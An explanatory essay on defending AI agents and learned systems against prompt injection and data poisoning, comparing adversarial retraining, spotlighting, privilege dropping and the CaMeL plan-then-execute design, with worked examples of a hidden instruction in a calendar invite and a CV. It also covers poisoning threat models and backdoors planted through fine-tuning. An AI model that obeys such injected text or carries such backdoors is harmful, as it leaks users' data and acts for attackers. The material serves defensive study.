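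Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to the defence they face have defeated most published defences against prompt injection. The same happened when He and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model that OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy. An attack program that could rewrite its text up to 248 times hijacked the model on 37 of 40 tasks, although the researchers had picked tasks on which simpler attacks had already worked against another model.

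The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C lists training among the methods researchers are exploring. The two sides differ mainly on how much a developer should let a system depend on training.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Training against prompt injection works much like adversarial training for image classifiers. The developer runs an automated attacker, keeps the attacks that succeed, and retrains the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection of successful attacks often didn't give a better defence.

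They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. The difference was much smaller against Llama-8B, where PISmith collected 1,783 working attacks and RL-Hammer collected 1,671.

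He and colleagues then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In one, the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In the other, the model was shown the attack and learned to copy the actions that the original model had taken when there was no attack. They tested the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful kind of attack hijacked the model. The last column is for a third collection, from He and colleagues' own attack program.

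| Model | Retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | by reward | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | by copying | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-8B | by reward | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-8B | by copying | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four tests. He and colleagues think this is at least partly because many of the attacks were rewordings of one another. An attack program is rewarded for succeeding, so it tends to reuse a trick that works. Both programs include a measure to encourage variety, but it is based on wording. RL-Hammer's creators reported that their program could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of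 one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is weak. Three of the four gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith amount to one or two tasks. PISmith's collection for Llama-8B was only 7 percent larger, so the two tests on that model provide little evidence about the effect of size. The two tests on Qwen3-4B had opposite results, although the gap of 19 to 11 is much larger than the other. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

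PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, and they gave the best defence in all four tests, so size is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE uses a language model to describe the trick behind each successful attack, reduces the descriptions to 32 recurring tricks, and gives the attack program a larger reward for a success that the known tricks don't explain. To measure variety, He and colleagues scored how well the tricks in each collection explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. A language model assigned these scores, and He and colleagues haven't checked them against human judgement. They also don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

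Someone buying an AI agent has reason to ask how varied the vendor's test attacks were. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, remarks that when a vendor boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks, it is fair to wonder how many were really the same one.

Retraining can also make a model less useful. When Llama-8B was trained to imitate examples from RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks it could finish fell from 40 percent to about 16 percent. Some of its apparent resistance may have come from completing fewer tasks of any kind. PIPETTE's complete method, which also trains the model to check each planned action against the user's request, avoided this loss. Against three models trained this way, attackers with about 250 attempts hijacked at most 10 percent of the same 40 tasks.

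### Marking text and dropping privileges

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They prefer to restrict the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action, which limits the damage if the model is fooled.

A milder measure leaves the agent's powers unchanged and marks outside text so that the model is less likely to mistake it for an instruction. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a mark throughout it, or encoding it. All three are meant to make it clearer to the model where the text came from, and the paper reports that they made attacks significantly less successful.

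Marking untrusted text may help mainly for some reason other than making its source obvious. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a mark after every eight characters of an email. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made Google's Gemini models less likely to respond to it. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, this kind of defence lowered the average success rate of five attacks only from 33.3 to 29.1 percent. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder, but warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

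David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This applies the principle of least privilege based on who wrote the text. A company wouldn't let a stranger send email from its account, so a model shouldn't be able to do so while it is reading email from strangers.

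Under this rule, the recruiter's model can't approve interviews or open other applicants' files while it reads a CV, because the applicant can't do either. But the hidden line can still raise the score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each document to a separate copy of the model and accepting only a narrow kind of answer, such as a number or a yes or no. An applicant can then influence only their own score. If the software automatically invites whoever scores highest, the hidden line can still get the applicant an interview, so a person should read the CV before anyone acts on the score.

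### One email task, step by step

Dropping privileges is awkward when one task involves both reading strangers' text and using a powerful tool. A developer can handle such a task by separating planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. An attacker has sent her a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to email her private messages to an outside address.

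An ordinary agent reads the calendar, adds the contents to its sequence of tokens, and chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. If it follows the hidden instruction, it can use its tools to find the messages and send them.

In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute, a planning model sees the user's request but never the calendar. It writes a short program:

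1. Read today's calendar and store the contents as *schedule*.
2. Have a second model turn *schedule* into a tidy list and store it as *summary*.
3. Email *summary* to John Doe.

Ordinary software then runs the program. The first step loads the attacker's invitation, but the planning model has already finished its work and never reads it. The second model reads the invitation and may well follow the hidden instruction, but it is *quarantined*, meaning it has no tools, so it can only write something strange in *summary*. In the third step, the software sends *summary* to the address that the program fixed before anything opened the calendar. The private messages are safe because no step of the program accesses them.

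The attacker can still change what the boss reads. The summary might contain a request for John Doe to approve a payment, sent from his colleague's real account.

Other tasks leave more room for attack. If the user says "reply to this email with the information the sender is asking for", the sender decides both what the assistant looks up and who receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for extra confidential information and conceal it in the reply, even while following the planned order of steps.

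The assistant could ask the user to approve every outgoing email, which would catch some attacks. Approving emails is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, and people who have to approve many actions start approving them without looking. Even a careful reader may not notice data concealed in an email. David C also advises logging what the model does, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right and their failed attempts can reveal them.

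Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this type, called CaMeL, in 2025. He and colleagues measured how much usefulness it lost on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The table compares CaMeL with no defence and with PIPETTE's complete training method. The attack figures are averages over five kinds of prewritten attack, with 420 attacked tasks for each kind, and the last column covers 97 tasks without an attack.

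| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-8B | none | 13.5% | 33.0% | 40.2% |
| Llama-8B | CaMeL | 1.3% | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

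Without an attack, Qwen3-4B finished 56 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it, while Llama-8B finished one more with it. Under attack, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by about seven percentage points for Qwen3-4B and five for Llama-8B. In some tasks the agent must choose its next step based on what it has just read, and a system that separates planning from reading can block such steps even when they are legitimate. The real drop under attack is probably smaller than the one in the table, because an undefended agent is counted as finishing the user's task even if it also carried out the attacker's.

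The trained models did better than CaMeL in nearly every column, but the comparison favours them. The attacks were fixed in advance, and He and colleagues didn't test CaMeL against attackers who could keep rewriting their text. Against such attackers, PIPETTE's training still failed on some tasks, and nobody knows how it would do against a cleverer one. CaMeL's protection against new steps in the plan doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. Both models are also small, and a stronger one might write plans that fail on fewer tasks. A developer can combine the two methods, using training to make the model harder to fool and a fixed plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

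## The case for distrusting inputs by default, premise by premise

An assistant that has no access to private files can't leak them, even if it treats all its input as trustworthy. Security authorities recommend similar caution about all the data a machine-learning system takes in, but they differ on what it requires. The argument for this caution has four premises, each of which faces serious objections.

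### What the authorities advise

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its provider. They called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and many developers relied on unvetted public data. They gave engineers questions for a security review rather than telling them to stop using such data. The questions included whether a supplier would be able to report a break-in, and how the engineers would attack their own data sources if they wanted to harm a competitor.

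Official guidance from 2025 has different priorities. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends authoritative sources wherever possible and formal certificates from suppliers. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which became a European standard in December, allows public data but requires developers to record where it came from and how they obtained it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, suggests treating the finished model as untrusted too, and designing the software around it to limit the harm from any output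 an attacker controls.

The authorities disagree most about suppliers. Microsoft tells its engineers to assume that a supplier is compromised, while the NSA and its partners would accept a certificate that covers only the problems the supplier knows about. They also treat cost differently. ETSI lets a system's operator weigh the cost of each control against the organisation's tolerance for risk, while Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because it depends on the use.

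Sources seem to disagree about how hard poisoning is. The NSA and its partners call it reasonably straightforward to buy lapsed domains or edit Wikipedia just before it is copied, while Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world. Both can be right, since getting a picture into a data set is much easier than making it have the intended effect.

Two pieces of the agencies' technical advice look doubtful. The agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it, but Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that extra clean text made little difference to a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that a gradual change in a system's behaviour is more likely to be natural drift and an abrupt one an attack, but an attacker who steered a detector slowly, as in Barreno and colleagues' sphere example, would cause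 a change that looked like natural drift.

### The four premises

The reasons behind this advice fit together as an argument:

1. A learned system's behaviour depends on its data, and there is no separate specification to check it against.
2. Outsiders can influence some of that data.
3. Nobody can reliably recognise harmful data in advance.
4. Misplaced trust costs more than distrust.

If all four premises are true of a system, its owner should not trust data without evidence that it is trustworthy. The argument depends on every premise. For example, if a filter could reliably recognise harmful data, the owner could run the filter and trust the rest.

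### No specification to check against

Some learned systems do have a specification for at least part of their work. A program can check whether a chess move is legal or a mathematical proof is valid, regardless of the data used to train the model that produced it. Poisoned training data can make such a model less useful, but a sound checker will still reject any invalid proof it produces.

Gilmer and colleagues raise another difficulty, that an attacker can also fool systems that aren't learned with a well-chosen input. Hand-written classifiers make mistakes, and camouflage and disguises work on people. In their view, learned systems differ because they may fail in ways that are unlike the past failures of people or software and that tests on held-out data may not reveal.

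The premise is well supported for most classification tasks. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to the software, and report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that many of the systems had no clear definition of a valid input. Even a clear definition can be hard to enforce. A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign projected onto a wall, but the large image collections don't label projected or printed signs differently from real ones, so a detector trained on them learns to accept all of them. Data for detecting fake speech is also limited. The standard collection had 18,000 utterances, while a collection for recognising spoken words had more than 65,000.

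### A hospital that trains only on its own records

A developer can try to keep outsiders away from the data. Suppose a hospital uses only its own past records to train a model that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Nobody can alter those records by buying a lapsed domain or commenting on a web page.

Outsiders supply some of the data in a hospital's own records. Patients describe their symptoms, other clinics send letters, and manufacturers update the software in the monitors. An employee could also alter the records, and the NSA and its partners advise guarding against insiders from the moment data arrives. Patients also supply the model's inputs once it is in use, so restricting the training data doesn't stop outsiders from influencing its output. Someone who is tired of waiting has a reason to exaggerate chest pain, and can do so without knowing anything about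 machine learning.

But closed data does reduce the number of possible attackers, and it comes with evidence that a web crawl lacks. The hospital knows who made each entry and often what happened to the patient afterwards. If a blood test confirmed a heart attack, the hospital has good reason to trust that diagnosis. Distrusting inputs by default therefore takes the hospital fairly little extra work, because it mostly means using evidence it already keeps.

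Honest mistakes may well be a greater danger than attacks. Suppose that after a software update, the sensors in one ward read blood oxygen two points too high. Every value is plausible, so the readings pass range checks, and a model trained on them learns to underestimate how ill some patients are. A team that asks what evidence supports each source might compare the sensors with blood samples and find the fault, which a team thinking only about attackers could miss. The same comparison could also reveal deliberate tampering.

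The hospital's closed data describes only the patients it has treated, so the model may do badly on a disease that is common elsewhere. Outside records would help, but they would need checks of their own.

### Can filters stop the attacks that really happen?

Filters may catch most real attacks, even if no filter catches everything, because most real attackers seem to use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. The detector passed pages it was unsure about to human analysts, and the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these pages. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and there was no sign of computed changes.

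This is good evidence that crude attacks are common and that a detector backed by human analysts can deal with many of them, but not that sophisticated attacks are rare. The sample included only pages the detector could not classify confidently, so a page it confidently misclassified as safe would never have reached the analysts.

Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their tests that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. If a developer retrains a detector to reject projected signs, attackers can switch to another method. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly. Poisoned data that gets through a filter still matters, because Kearns and Li's limit applies even to the best possible learner.

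A more modest aim is to make attacks take more effort. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term *work factor* for the effort needed to break a defence compared with the attacker's resources. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. They suggest that a system should stop answering someone who has sent several bad inputs. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success and the system blocks an account after five, an attacker has a 23 percent chance per account and needs between four and five accounts on average. This defence is strong if opening an account requires a passport, but weak if it requires only an email address.

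### Attackers nobody has found

Some critics think much of the research on adversarial examples prepares for attackers who don't exist. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, in which the attacker starts with a correctly classified input and may change it only slightly. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system and also examined the threats to that system.

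They suggest asking what each attacker has to preserve in the input. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition system anything. Someone who wants to get past both a camera and a guard must look like a real person, and a good prosthetic disguise would work better than specially printed glasses because it also fools the guard. Neither attacker needs to limit themselves to changes too small for people to notice.

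Evtimov and colleagues came to the same view after examining deployed products. Most of the relevant attackers couldn't make tiny changes to a model's input, and they weren't limited to tiny changes. Existing defences therefore gave no guarantee against the most likely attacks. Many of the weaknesses they found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models acted on it.

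Reviews of supposedly real attacks support the criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some of the attacks would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. Academics had carried out others without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry, could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients.

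*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. An outsider normally can't see such a detector's gradients or send it queries, so most defences against gradient attacks have major drawbacks and little benefit there. However, attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. The attacker still needs some way to tell which change worked best, so this method doesn't help against a detector that never returns results to the attacker.

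The documented incidents mostly fit the critics' description:

- **Face recognition.** In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a service that US states used to verify people's identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of someone else. In 2022, prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.
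- **Systems that keep learning.** Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware so that the service would misclassify it.
- **Commercial security products.** Researchers have evaded several malware and email filters, but Vassilev and colleagues note that these demonstrations didn't lead to attacks in the wild.
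- **The campaigns of 2026.** Poison Fountain has had no demonstrated effect on a trained model.

No known attacker in these cases computed a small change to an input, so the critics are right that robustness to small perturbations is a poor measure of how secure most products are. But strangers did choose inputs and training data for their own benefit, which is the behavior the rule of distrust addresses. The man who wore a wig in front of the camera is one example.

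The absence of known gradient attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. A defender sees the input but not how the attacker made it, and a company that discovers an attack may not publish it. Past attackers may be a poor guide to future ones. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than human testers did, and people running such a program wouldn't need much expertise.

### What distrust costs

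Some defenses against untrusted inputs have serious drawbacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a car maker should want a stop-sign detector that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs, since the car must cope with missing signs anyway. Vassilev and colleagues write that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy and fairness. They also note that in fields such as avionics, formal proofs that software is correct cost so much that developers mainly use them where regulations require it.

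Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much each error costs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 5.9 percentage points more ordinary images than the best ordinary model, but it withstands attacks on about 75 percent of images, where an ordinary model typically withstands none. If every error costs the same, the robust model is the better choice only when attacks make up more than

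5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3) ≈ 7 percent

of all inputs. If an error caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300. This favours robustness for a system that guards a bank vault, say, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays within the budget the model was trained for, which the documented attackers didn't do.

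Other forms of distrust take little effort, such as recording where a file came from or removing a tool that an assistant never uses. Both also help with honest mistakes. The claim that misplaced trust does more harm than distrust is therefore safe for measures like these. Extending it to adversarial training, or to giving up web data altogether, requires an estimate for the particular system.

### Who checks the checker?

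In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide malicious code in a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a computer can run. His compiler secretly added a second password whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and added both tricks to that version. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the source code, and they would survive in every later version without anyone being able to find them by reading the source. He concluded that people can't fully trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves.

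Learned systems have the same problem in more places. A team that distrusts its training data may filter it with a second model, but that model also learned from data. If antivirus products supply the labels for a malware detector, the team is also trusting whatever those products learned from. Evtimov and colleagues expect models that check inputs to have adversarial examples of their own, and leave open whether a single input could fool both the checker and the model it protects. The official remedies also require trusting someone, whether the issuer of a signed database's certificates or the moderators who correct a delayed copy of Wikipedia.

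A developer who trusted nothing without evidence could never start, because the source of the evidence would also have to be trusted. In practice, people use independent checks. David A. Wheeler later showed how to catch Thompson's trick with a second, unrelated compiler. The developer uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

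Independent checks help with data too. If two filters each miss 10 percent of the poison and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent gets past both. If both filters were trained on the same web pages, they could miss the same 10 percent. It is hard to tell from the outside whether their mistakes are related. Wheeler's method has no close equivalent for poisoned data, because even a second training run that nobody tampered with would learn from the same poison if it used the same data.

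The regress therefore limits the rule but doesn't refute it. An owner has to stop checking at some point, and can choose one that an attacker would find hard to reach. For the hospital, that might be a blood test from its own laboratory.

### Rejecting data or limiting its authority

None of the authorities asks for a ban on unverified data, although the advice to avoid web-crawled data comes close to one for organisations that can't check that data. The rule would be unworkable as a ban, because the hospital would have to ignore what its patients say and a developer would have hardly any text for pretraining a language model.

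The rule makes more sense if data gets authority in proportion to the evidence for it. A patient's report of chest pain is enough for a nurse to run a heart test, but not enough for a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. The same principle underlies David C's advice to lower a model's privileges while it reads a stranger's text, and ETSI's requirement that an AI system get only the permissions it needs on other systems. Gilmer and colleagues mention malware detectors that companies deploy assuming a determined attacker can fool them. Such a detector can send suspicious files to the right human expert, so a mistake matters less than if the detector made the final decision.

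An input's influence is much harder to limit during training than when the model is in use. Developers can block a deployed model from using a tool, but ordinary gradient descent has no setting that lets a model learn a document's vocabulary without also learning its false claims. Developers can at least limit how much each source contributes. If they accept only ten documents per website, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents has to use 25 sites. That isn't much protection, because lapsed domains are cheap and an attacker can post comments on other people's pages.

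Fewer than a hundred poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to inspect, however, and a developer can demand stronger evidence that they are trustworthy. Nobody can collect that much evidence about every pretraining document, so the developer has to accept some without it and, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest, limit what the finished model may do.
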